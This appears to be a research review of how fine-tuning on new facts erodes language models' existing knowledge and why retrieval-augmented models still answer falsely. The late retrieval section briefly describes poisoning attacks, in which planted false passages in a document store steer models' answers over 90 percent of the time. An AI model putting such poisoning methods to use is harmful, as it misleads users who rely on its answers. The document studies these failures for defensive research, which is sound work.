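Partway through training, a model may recognize a fact that it can't yet recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this with 150 invented facts, each written as ten sentences. They fully fine-tuned two sizes of model from each of four families. After every pass through the training data, they asked each model open questions, such as what cures an invented disease, and also asked it whether proposed answers were correct. Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong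 ones each counted for half of the score on proposed answers, so a model couldn't do well by always agreeing.

In all eight models, recognition improved before recall. At some stages of training, a model could judge proposed answers with accuracy well above chance but produce almost none of them itself. More training usually closed this gap, though it never closed in Phi-4 Mini, a small model. The gap did not show in the training loss, which could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

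A yes-or-no or multiple-choice test could therefore suggest that training had succeeded when users would still get false answers to open questions.

Davidson and colleagues found the same gap in large commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score only 50 percent of the time, but it accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones. Both abilities were stronger for recent games and for share prices, which more web pages report, and weaker for winning lottery numbers. They couldn't count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

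After further training on unrelated facts, the smaller models' recall of the invented facts fell sharply, while their recognition of them declined more slowly.

This persistence is a problem when a fact changes. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training, but the new sentences did not state that the old answer was wrong. The models began to give the new answer to open questions, but when asked about each answer separately, they often accepted both the old and the new. A model retrained to name Jonas Brandt instead of Mira Solt as the designer of the Orrin Bridge might answer "Jonas Brandt" and still agree that Solt designed it.

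## Does training on new facts damage what the model already knew?

Training on new facts often damages what a model already knew. It can make the model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly, and it can weaken skills such as mathematics. The damage depends on how long training lasts, how much the new subjects resemble familiar ones, and what else is in the training data. Some training methods prevent most of the damage, at least in tests with short answers.

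### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

To show that a model has lost a fact, researchers first have to establish that it had it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with SLiCK, which sorts facts by how often a model answers correctly before any fine-tuning. It works as follows for each question:

1. Write ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and their answers, followed by the question itself.
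2. For each prompt, collect one answer at temperature zero and 16 at a temperature of 0.5.
3. Compare all 170 answers with the reference answer and put the fact in one of four categories.

The table gives the rule for each category, an example, and its share of EntityQuestions, the question set they used.

| Category | Correct answers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten at temperature zero | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
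| Maybe known | Some of the ten at temperature zero | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | None at temperature zero, but at least one at 0.5 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | None | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

A model's weights may still contain a fact categorized as unknown. But after fine-tuning on other facts, models answered at most 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions correctly, so few of these facts were easy for the models to recall.

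### The effect of longer training

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions about 12 relations. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share with facts the model didn't know from zero to 100 percent. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pretraining.

They compared two stopping points. Early stopping ends training when accuracy on a separate set of questions is highest, which happened after 5 to 10 passes. Convergence took 50 passes, by which time the model answered every training question correctly.

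The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples from the training data barely changed test accuracy. By convergence, the unknown examples had lowered test accuracy, and a larger share of them lowered it more.

A simple formula describes the pattern. Let K be the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set, and let U be the same for unknown examples. Then

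`test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U`

The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy. If a model has learned a training set made up entirely of unknown facts, K is 0 and U is 1, so the formula gives an accuracy of 28.6 percent. The measured accuracy was 25.8 percent, down from 37.5 percent at early stopping.

These averages understate the damage because the model never knew the answers to many of the test questions. The next table splits the questions by category.

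| Training facts | Stopping point | All questions | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Early | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 |
| Unknown | Convergence | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 |
| Highly known | Convergence | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 8.5 |
| Maybe known | Convergence | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 | 12.9 |

After full training on unknown facts, accuracy on highly known facts fell by nearly 40 points. Training on maybe-known facts gave the best overall result, because it improved the model's recall of other facts it knew less reliably.

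The damage also spread to seven relations that did not appear in the training data. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. The effect on these relations was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 for U instead of −8.3. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning in general to give answers that its knowledge did not support.

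### Three explanations

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this explanation against two others:

- **Habit.** SFT rewards the model for answering every question, whether or not it knows the answer. If this causes the damage, any set of unknown facts should do about the same harm.
- **Storage.** New facts push out old ones when the model runs out of room. The damage should then affect old facts broadly and grow with the number of new ones.
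- **Interference.** Learning a new fact also changes the model's answers about similar subjects. The damage should then depend on how much the new subjects resemble the old ones.

They first fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell to 78 percent as the model learned the unknown ones. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8 percent, so the new facts had caused the loss.

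To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a country. Some places had names that combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the invented facts, whether there were a thousand or a million. Training on a million facts about places with name-like names lowered accuracy on real facts left out of training by up to 39 points, while training on facts about places with identifiers lowered it by between 0 and 4 points at every scale.

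They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like subject with pieces of identifiers. The table shows the results for 10,000 facts of each kind. The similarity score compares the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning for the invented places with those for real cities. A score of 1 would mean the vectors point in the same direction.

| Invented subjects | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
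|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence for interference, because the similarities existed before the damage and greater similarity went with more damage. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels made little difference, so the damage depended on the resemblance between subjects.

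The evidence against the other explanations is less complete. If each invented place is in one of about 200 countries, a million answers contain roughly 8 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, which would let a model of this size hold about 3 billion bits. Pretraining had already used some of that space, but the new facts probably didn't come close to filling the rest, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model is full.

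A habit of answering can't explain why training on names did much more damage than training on identifiers, because both rewarded the model for answering the same number of unknown questions. But Kaplan and colleagues measured damage only on facts the model already knew, so such a habit could still make the model invent answers to questions it had never been able to answer. Pletenev and colleagues saw something like this when their model stopped declining questions after training on ten new facts.

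### How learning about Bergadena can change the answer about Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model's factual memory as one large matrix, W. The model represents each subject x by a vector k_x, its key, and each possible answer y by a vector u_y. The matrix stores the facts as a sum of products:

`W = Σ u_answer(x) k_xᵀ`

To answer a question about x, the model scores every possible answer and chooses the highest:

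`score of y for x = u_yᵀ W k_x`

For Milan, "Italy" should have the highest score. Now suppose that the model trains on the invented fact that Bergadena is in Greece. With learning rate η, one training step changes the matrix by

`ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ`

where ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena, but it also changes the scores for Milan, because both subjects use the same matrix:

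`change in score of y for Milan = η u_yᵀ(u_Greece − ū) × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)`

The last part is the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. If both keys have length 1 and their overlap is 0.7, the training step pushes Milan toward Greece 70 percent as much as it pushes Bergadena. The same step for Loc_fcfb46ee would push Milan much less if its key hardly overlapped with Milan's.

One such push rarely changes an answer, but thousands can add up. The chance of losing a stored fact is roughly

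`Pr(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )`

Here m is the lead of the correct answer over the next-best answer before training, d is the length of the key vectors, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new subjects. The function g falls as its input rises, so facts with a large lead are safer. This fits another of their results: ordinary fine-tuning caused a drop of about 21 points on maybe-known facts and 13 on highly known ones.

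The formula is only a rough guide, and it fails if the table's similarities are used as overlaps. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would give an S of at least 200,000, while S for 10,000 name-like subjects can't exceed 10,000. The identifiers should then have done more damage, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Much of the measured similarity may come from features that all these vectors share but that have little effect on which country the model chooses. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula to predict which kinds of facts do more damage, not how much damage they do.

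### Why confidence appears before knowledge

A model can also be confidently wrong about people who weren't in its training data. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how this develops by training a 44-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of invented people. The model first learned how common each birthplace, employer and other detail was. Its progress then stalled before it began to connect particular people with their details.

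Before the model linked names to personal details, its predictions about unfamiliar people were suitably uncertain. If there are 200 equally common birthplaces, the best prediction for an unfamiliar person gives each a probability of 0.5 percent. But as soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give high probabilities to wrong details about people outside its training data. The memory that produces a birthplace for a familiar name probably produces one for an unfamiliar name too. The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those in its training data, so its confidence could help to detect some of these errors.

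False confidence makes it harder to teach the model about new people, because training has to correct the wrong predictions first. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, so early stopping, which protected PaLM 2-S, would not have helped. The results may differ because Gekhman and colleagues usually mixed known facts with the unknown ones, or because Zucchet and colleagues used a much smaller model.

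Mixing in biographies of the original people, a method known as replay, helped only partly. The new examples still changed the shared memory, and accuracy still dropped at the start, but the model recovered more of its old knowledge by the end.

Zucchet and colleagues traced most of the damage to the MLP blocks. The model's attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and a small network without attention lost old facts in much the same way. When they fine-tuned a model on people it had seen only rarely during pretraining, its accuracy on them rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent without a sudden collapse. Training a model on facts it has rarely seen therefore seems much safer than training it on new ones.

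### Which questions suffer most

Real training data mix many kinds of facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (November 2025) examined which kinds a model recalls less accurately when only some of the training facts are new. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of them and tested it on questions about the other 1,000. In each variant of the fine-tuning data, they replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about the remaining 1,000 people, whom the model did not know.

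Accuracy on that attribute fell by about half or more. For birth years, it dropped from 54.9 to 25.2 percent, and for universities from 44.2 to 17.9 percent. Accuracy on the other three attributes, where the training facts were all known, fell much less. Accuracy on real facts from Wikidata fell from 19.9 percent to between 14.3 and 17.9 percent.

Even a small number of unknown facts seriously reduced accuracy if the training data included no known facts about the same attribute. When the data included some known facts about that attribute, accuracy declined gradually at first and fell sharply only when unknown facts dominated. A developer who adds one new kind of information, such as product codes, may therefore do more harm than the overall share of new facts suggests.

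Training on new facts also damaged performance on tasks that require several steps. In one, the model had to recall a person's major and list every other letter of its first word. After the model was trained on this task with unknown people, its accuracy on the same task for familiar people fell from 70.7 to 14.1 percent. Its accuracy when asked only for a person's major also fell, from 29.7 to 19.0 percent.

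Dang and colleagues then reworded the tasks to find out how the damage spreads. The table shows the loss on each version after the model was trained on the original task with unknown people.

| Test question, compared with the training question | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Same question | 25.6 |
| Similar words, same meaning | 18.8 |
| Similar words, different meaning | 16.6 |
| Different words, same meaning | 6.7 |
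| Different words, different meaning | 5.9 |

Shared wording contributed far more to the damage than shared meaning did. Together with the results on invented place names, this suggests that training on new facts damages existing knowledge more when the questions about each are worded similarly, whether in the subject's name or in the rest of the question.

Continued pretraining could cause the same damage. When Dang and colleagues trained on the questions and answers as plain text, the damage was fairly mild at first, but it became severe when they used smaller batches, and so more updates. With the smallest batches, replacing the known birth-year questions with unknown ones cut accuracy on birth years from 41.9 to 1.9 percent.

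They also found that the model paid less attention to the person's name as accuracy fell, and that limiting changes in the attention layers' output reduced the damage. This seems to conflict with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues observed. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the MLP blocks caused almost as much forgetting as training every weight, so old facts can disappear without any change to the attention weights. But changed MLP blocks pass different vectors to later layers, which could shift attention to different words even if the attention weights stay the same.

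### Reducing the damage

Early stopping is the simplest protection, but it works by ending training before the model has learned most of the new facts, so it is little use for adding them. Leaving unknown facts out of the training data has the same drawback.

Even training only on familiar facts can do some harm. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models only on maybe-known facts. Afterward, about 9 percent of Qwen2-7B's highly known facts had dropped to weakly known or unknown, compared with about 1 percent of LLaMA3-8B's. Some facts change category by chance when the same model is tested twice, so training did not cause all of these losses. In a second round of training, Li, Fu and colleagues added facts that the model had come to know better, along with a sample of highly known facts to guard against such losses.

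Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With equal numbers of known and unknown examples, a model trained to convergence on the original answers answered every test question and got 38.8 percent right. The model trained with the replacements answered 55.6 percent of the questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Across all the questions, correct answers fell to about 34 percent, but wrong answers fell from about 61 to 21 percent. The model learned none of the unknown facts, so this method reduces hallucination without adding knowledge.

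Freezing part of the model has a similar drawback. The table gives results from Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, penalizes changes to the weights that seem most important for earlier knowledge.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
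| MLP blocks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format and did little damage to what it already knew, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. This method can suit a developer who wants to change a model's style. It protected existing knowledge less reliably in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where the same protection required training only one kind of attention matrix.

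Self-distillation was the only method in the table that learned the new facts and kept most of the old ones. It works in two stages:

1. Train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format. Save a frozen copy as the teacher.
2. Continue training on known and new facts together, with an added penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions.

The loss in the second stage is

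`L = L_task + λ τ² · average D_KL( p_teacher ‖ p_student )`

L_task is the usual next-token loss, and the second term is the penalty, averaged over the tokens in the training text. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the temperature τ controls how sharply both sets of probabilities favor the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. A lower λ let the model learn faster but forget more, while a higher one slowed learning.

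The teacher here doesn't have the new facts, unlike the teacher in Rakotonirina and colleagues' method, which had the new document in its prompt. Its purpose is to keep the student's other predictions stable while the student learns the new answers through the ordinary loss. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell about 2 points from its peak, instead of about 15.

The penalty has to protect competing answers. In a test with name-like places, applying it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. Protecting these answers by limiting changes to the weights is harder, because a small change can put "Greece" ahead of "Italy".

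Self-distillation also worked in the larger models. Accuracy on old facts stayed at about 95 percent, compared with 85 to 86 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

Changing the order of the training data can also help. Dang and colleagues found that training a model on unknown facts and then on a small batch of known ones worked better than mixing the same examples throughout. When known facts made up 20 percent of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and it improved even for attributes that the final batch did not cover.

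Replay normally requires the old training data, which most developers who fine-tune someone else's model don't have. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text the model generates can replace this data if the model has enough capacity for both old and new material. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single new task.

### Adding facts one after another

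A model that is updated regularly can also lose facts it learned in earlier updates. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts. For each fact, they trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

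When each fact's training data repeated one statement in two formats, the final model correctly answered only 1 percent of questions about the first 19 facts. It answered 46 percent correctly when each fact had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. In a separate test, accuracy on the original fact depended on how the later facts were trained, while the original fact's own training made no clear difference. The model correctly answered 8 to 9 percent of questions about the original fact after learning ten later facts by repetition, compared with 44 to 48 percent after learning ten from varied examples.

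O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation with the new fact in the teacher's prompt. Accuracy on earlier facts was 13 percent when the student trained on answers written by the teacher, and 27 to 31 percent when it trained on its own answers. This fits a hypothesis in *MixSD* (2026) that forgetting grows with the mismatch between the training text and what the model would have written itself. But ordinary SFT on varied examples written by another model gave the highest accuracy, 46 percent, so mismatch can't be the only factor. The methods may also have differed in how well they taught each fact initially.

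Separating the LoRA updates did not solve the problem either. A penalty made successive adapters respond to more distinct inputs, but on questions that required using earlier facts, accuracy was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it.

Some of the forgotten facts had left traces in the model. In 54 cases, a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, but in the median case the sentence stating that fact had kept 69 percent of the log-probability it gained when the model first learned it. Reasoning might recover some of these facts, but the experiments don't show whether it would, because O'Neill and colleagues switched reasoning off and Kaplan and colleagues used models that were not trained to reason.

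### Longer answers

Most of these tests asked for a name, a place or a date. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned their small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with written answers. These training answers were longer, but the factual test still used short ones. The model's accuracy on 229 familiar facts peaked at 86.9 percent during training and ended at 79.5 percent, only 2.6 points below where it started. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85.2 percent, and the model followed instructions about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning.

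Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning on long answers in *Stick to What You Know*. They took 3,468 prompts and answers written by people and used a language model to split the answers into separate claims. To find out which claims Qwen 3 4B already knew, they asked it several questions about each one. They then rewrote the answers to remove the claims it did not know, about a fifth of those that required factual knowledge, and compared fine-tuning on the original and rewritten answers.

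The two models then wrote biographies of 500 people, and a fact-checking system compared each claim with Wikipedia. Of the claims that the system could judge, 36.0 percent were supported for the model trained on the original answers and 56.2 percent for the model trained on the rewritten ones. These figures imply that the first model made about 9,000 unsupported claims and the second about 2,000.

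The model also declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 before, and the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the other model had made false claims. In a second test, on a wider range of subjects, this model also refused some questions about well-known ones.

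## Why do models still give false answers when they can retrieve?

Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't erase old facts the way training can, but it can still lead to false answers in other ways. The table gives five causes, using the example question "Who designed the Orrin Bridge?" The correct answer is Mira Solt.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The search misses the needed text | It returns pages about other bridges, and the model names the designer of one of them. |
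| Other text distracts the model | The right page is in the prompt next to one about the engineer Jonas Brandt, and the model names Brandt. |
| The text is incomplete | The page says the designer came from Tartu but gives no name, and the model guesses. |
| The text contradicts the weights | The page names Solt, but the model learned "Brandt" in pretraining and gives that answer. |
| The text is false | The page names Brandt by mistake, and the model repeats the error. |

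### How much of the error comes from search?

Retrieval recall, r, is the share of questions for which the search returns the needed page. If a is the accuracy on those questions and b is the accuracy on the rest, then

`accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b`

For Mistral 7B on PopQA, Soudani and colleagues measured everything except b. Their best retriever found the right page for 59.4 percent of questions. Accuracy was 80.3 percent when they always supplied that page and 60.1 percent when they used the retriever, so

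`0.601 = 0.594 × 0.803 + 0.406 × b`

which makes b about 0.31. Without any documents, Mistral answered 21.5 percent of the questions correctly, so it apparently did better with the wrong page than with none.

Mistral failed to answer 39.9 percent of the questions correctly. By the same formula, about 28 of those points come from questions where the search missed the page, and the other 12 from questions where it found the page. A perfect search would therefore help more than perfect reading, but it would still leave about 20 percent of the questions without a correct answer. Some of the failures may be refusals, which the test did not count separately.

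The calculation assumes, among other things, that a page counts as missed only if it doesn't contain the answer. But Soudani and colleagues counted a search as a miss even if another passage it returned contained the answer, which probably explains much of the difference between 0.31 and 0.215. On WitQA, the same calculation gives a b of 0.70 for Mistral, compared with 0.51 without documents. But for Llama 3 on PopQA, b is 0.32, the same as without documents. Useful passages may have corrected some of its answers while misleading ones made others wrong.

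Another assumption is that a is the same whether a real search finds the right page or the researchers supply it. The results with three passages suggest that it isn't. The retriever's top three included the right page for 80.9 percent of PopQA questions, and Mistral's accuracy was 65.2 percent. When Soudani and colleagues put the right page first, accuracy with three passages was 81.6 percent. If a were the same in both cases, b would have to be negative, because 0.809 × 0.816 is 0.660, which is more than 0.652. Mistral must therefore have done worse when the search found the right page than when the researchers supplied it. Distracting passages may have been ranked above the right page, or the search may have succeeded on questions that were harder to answer.

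*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested the effect of distracting passages on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt had five passages. When all five were relevant, 56.9 percent of the attempted answers exactly matched the reference, compared with 54.9 percent when two were similar-looking passages without the answer. This was a mild test, because the other three passages were still relevant, though some were repeats.

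### What embedding search can't return

Some search failures have a mathematical cause. Embedding search usually represents each document and each question as a single vector. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved that when vectors have a fixed number of dimensions, there can be sets of k documents that no query will return as its top k results.

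Suppose there are n documents and all vectors have length 1 in the geometric sense, so every score lies between −1 and 1. The right documents must beat all the others by a margin of at least 2γ. If C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

`d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)`

The proof works by counting how many question vectors can fit into the space:

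1. Each set of k documents needs a question vector that retrieves it.
2. If two sets differ, at least one document belongs only to the first and another only to the second. Each question vector must rank these two documents in the opposite order, with the full margin. This forces the question vectors to be at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ.
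4. Comparing volumes shows that at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such balls can fit.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to retrieve every possible pair of documents, at least 425 to retrieve every set of 100, and at least 3,296 to retrieve every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions, while large web search systems often use fewer than 1,000.

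Retrieval needs more dimensions than this minimum. Weller and colleagues also removed the language model and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test answers, which no real system could do. Even then, 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions to make every pair retrievable, although the theoretical minimum is 4. Extending the trend, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for all pairs of about 4 million documents.

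They then built a simple dataset called LIMIT, with 50,000 documents that each briefly describe a person and what they like. Its 1,000 questions all have the form "Who likes X?", and each has two correct documents. The best embedding models struggled to place even 20 percent of the correct documents in their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, no model placed all the correct ones in its top 20.

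The proof doesn't fully explain these failures, because today's embedding models seem to have weaknesses well before they reach the proven limit. Vectors with 12 dimensions can solve the 46-document version when researchers fit them directly, yet embedding models with thousands of dimensions can't. Training one model on similar questions hardly helped.

Questions about a single fact usually need only one document. For a million documents and k = 1, the formula requires only 6 dimensions, so this limit can't explain why Soudani and colleagues' retriever missed so many pages. The limit matters more for questions that combine documents in unusual ways, such as a request for novels that date from 1849 or are by George Sand. The theorem doesn't show which combinations a given model will miss, and it doesn't apply to searches that may return some wrong documents.

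BM25, a search method that matches words, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, but its score on the small version fell by 89 percent when Weller and colleagues replaced words in the documents with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when they put the 46 documents in its prompt. A language model can therefore rescore a short list of results well, but it can't recover a document that the first search left out.

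### When the text is incomplete

A search can return text on the right subject that still doesn't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

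This definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a system can apply it to new questions. On 115 difficult examples that people had labelled, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly 93 percent of the time. The percentages in the table show how four models answered the same examples.

| Model | Sufficient: right / declined / wrong | Insufficient: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
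| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

Claude gave false answers more than ten times as often when the retrieved text was insufficient as when it was sufficient, while GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. Only 52 of the examples had insufficient text, so a single answer changes the rates for that group by about two percentage points.

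Joren and colleagues also used larger question sets, in which the text was often insufficient. In Musique, whose questions require several facts, the text was insufficient for 55.4 percent of the examples. There, the models tended to give false answers more often than they declined to answer.

Retrieval can also make models decline less often. Claude declined 84.1 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them, while Gemini's rate fell from 100 to 18.6 percent. Much of this drop is desirable because documents make more questions answerable, but models also attempt questions that the documents don't answer.

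A model that declined whenever the text was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. The larger models often answered 35 to 62 percent of such questions correctly, depending on the model and the question set. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could get right by chance. In others, the text supplied one missing fact and the model had already learned the rest. For example, one question asked which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, which a model might have learned in pretraining.

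The remedy that Joren and colleagues propose therefore combines two signals:

1. A smaller model judges whether the retrieved text is sufficient.
2. The answering model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, uses both signals to predict whether the answer is false.
4. The system declines if the predicted risk is above a threshold that the developer chooses.

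Adding the sufficiency signal to the model's confidence raised the share of attempted answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. However, it brought no improvement for Gemma on Musique.

Training the model to decline worked less well. Gekhman and colleagues had reduced false answers from a model without documents by training it to say "I don't know". Joren and colleagues tried something similar with retrieval, fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples. In 400 of them, the text was insufficient and the training answer was "I don't know". On Musique, the share of questions that the model declined fell from 11.8 to 2.2 percent, and the share it answered falsely rose from 59.4 to 74.8 percent. The other 1,600 examples, which trained the model to answer, may have had more effect than these 400.

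More recent tests suggest that newer models still have this problem. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient. When sources contradicted each other, many models relied on only one. Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction and declined to answer, but Claude models also tended to decline questions that the evidence did answer.

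Fact-checking systems also have trouble recognizing when evidence is conflicting or insufficient. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) reports that no system in one competition scored above 0.1 on claims where that was the correct verdict.

A document may answer only part of a question. A page might give the name of the Orrin Bridge's designer but not its opening date. If a user asks for both, the model should name the designer and decline to give the date. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that earlier tests of how models handle insufficient evidence score only one answer per question, so they can't measure whether a model does this.

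### When the text is false or contradicts the weights

A false page can be sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, because it supports a plausible answer. A model that checks only whether the text answers the question will therefore accept the page.

Setiawan tested this by changing the passages while keeping the questions the same. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where many questions need more than one passage. In the "missing" condition, none of the five passages contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one passage gave a false answer and the other four gave none. For example, Setiawan changed the singer of a song from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The correct response in both conditions was to decline to answer.

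The prompt told the models to use only the passages provided and to decline to answer if the passages lacked enough information. When the answer was missing, the models attempted at most 3 percent of the questions. When a passage contained a planted error, they attempted 41.6 percent. Of those answers, 3 percent were correct and 63 percent repeated the error, so the models repeated it on about a quarter of all questions with such a passage. Asking them to reason about the evidence first made little difference.

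These models followed the prompt, since the false passage appeared to contain enough information, so their answers matched the text but were wrong. The test was also harsh, because no other passage contradicted the false one and a model might not have learned the correct answer in training. All three models were small, so the rates may not apply to larger ones.

A second check compared the answer with the model's own memory. The system asked the same question again without documents, and declined to answer if the model confidently gave a different answer. This reduced the share of misleading questions that the models answered to 13.3 percent, but it also discarded many correct answers, because disagreement alone doesn't show whether the document or the memory is wrong. If the model wasn't confident without documents, the system accepted the answer based on them. The check therefore offers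 little protection for rare or recent facts, where retrieval is most useful.

Setiawan also tried a separate model that checked whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. This kept more of the correct answers, but it failed when the answer from memory was wrong and the false passage agreed with it.

Models don't always follow retrieved text when it contradicts what they learned in training. In earlier work that Setiawan reviews, Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in passages and found that models tended to keep answering from memory. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models readily followed contradictory text when it was coherent and convincing. The results may differ because the replacements in the older test were crude. Another study found that documents were less effective at changing a model's answer when the model's memory of the fact was inconsistent.

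A developer usually wants the model to follow the retrieved text, because that is how new documents correct outdated knowledge. Lewis and colleagues' experiment with political leaders relied on this. But a model that follows retrieved text is also vulnerable to false pages. Setiawan cites an estimate that about a quarter of the contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Setiawan also cites a study in which attacks that added five specially written passages per question to the document store succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

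### Errors with retrieved triplets

Triplets state facts more directly than ordinary text, but models can still misread or ignore them. Suppose the prompt contains (Orrin Bridge, designed by, Mira Solt) and (Orrin Bridge, opened by, Jonas Brandt). If the model names Brandt as the designer, it has confused the two relations. If it names a famous architect who appears in neither triplet, it has probably ignored them and answered from what it learned in training.

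In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) measured how often a system based on Baek and colleagues' method gave wrong answers. For each question, the system retrieved a small part of a knowledge graph, and the model could only answer with entities from that part or decline. The table gives the results on three test sets. WebQSP has questions that people typed into Google, ComplexWebQuestions adds conditions to such questions, and PUGG is in Polish.

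| Test set | False | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 46.2% | 47.9% | 5.8% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 55.1% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| PUGG | 62.9% | 24.9% | 12.2% |

The denominator for these shares is the number of entities returned plus the number of refusals, so a question with several answers counts more than once. An entity counts as false if it isn't among the reference answers. The retrieved part of the graph didn't always contain the right answer, so some of the errors came from the search.

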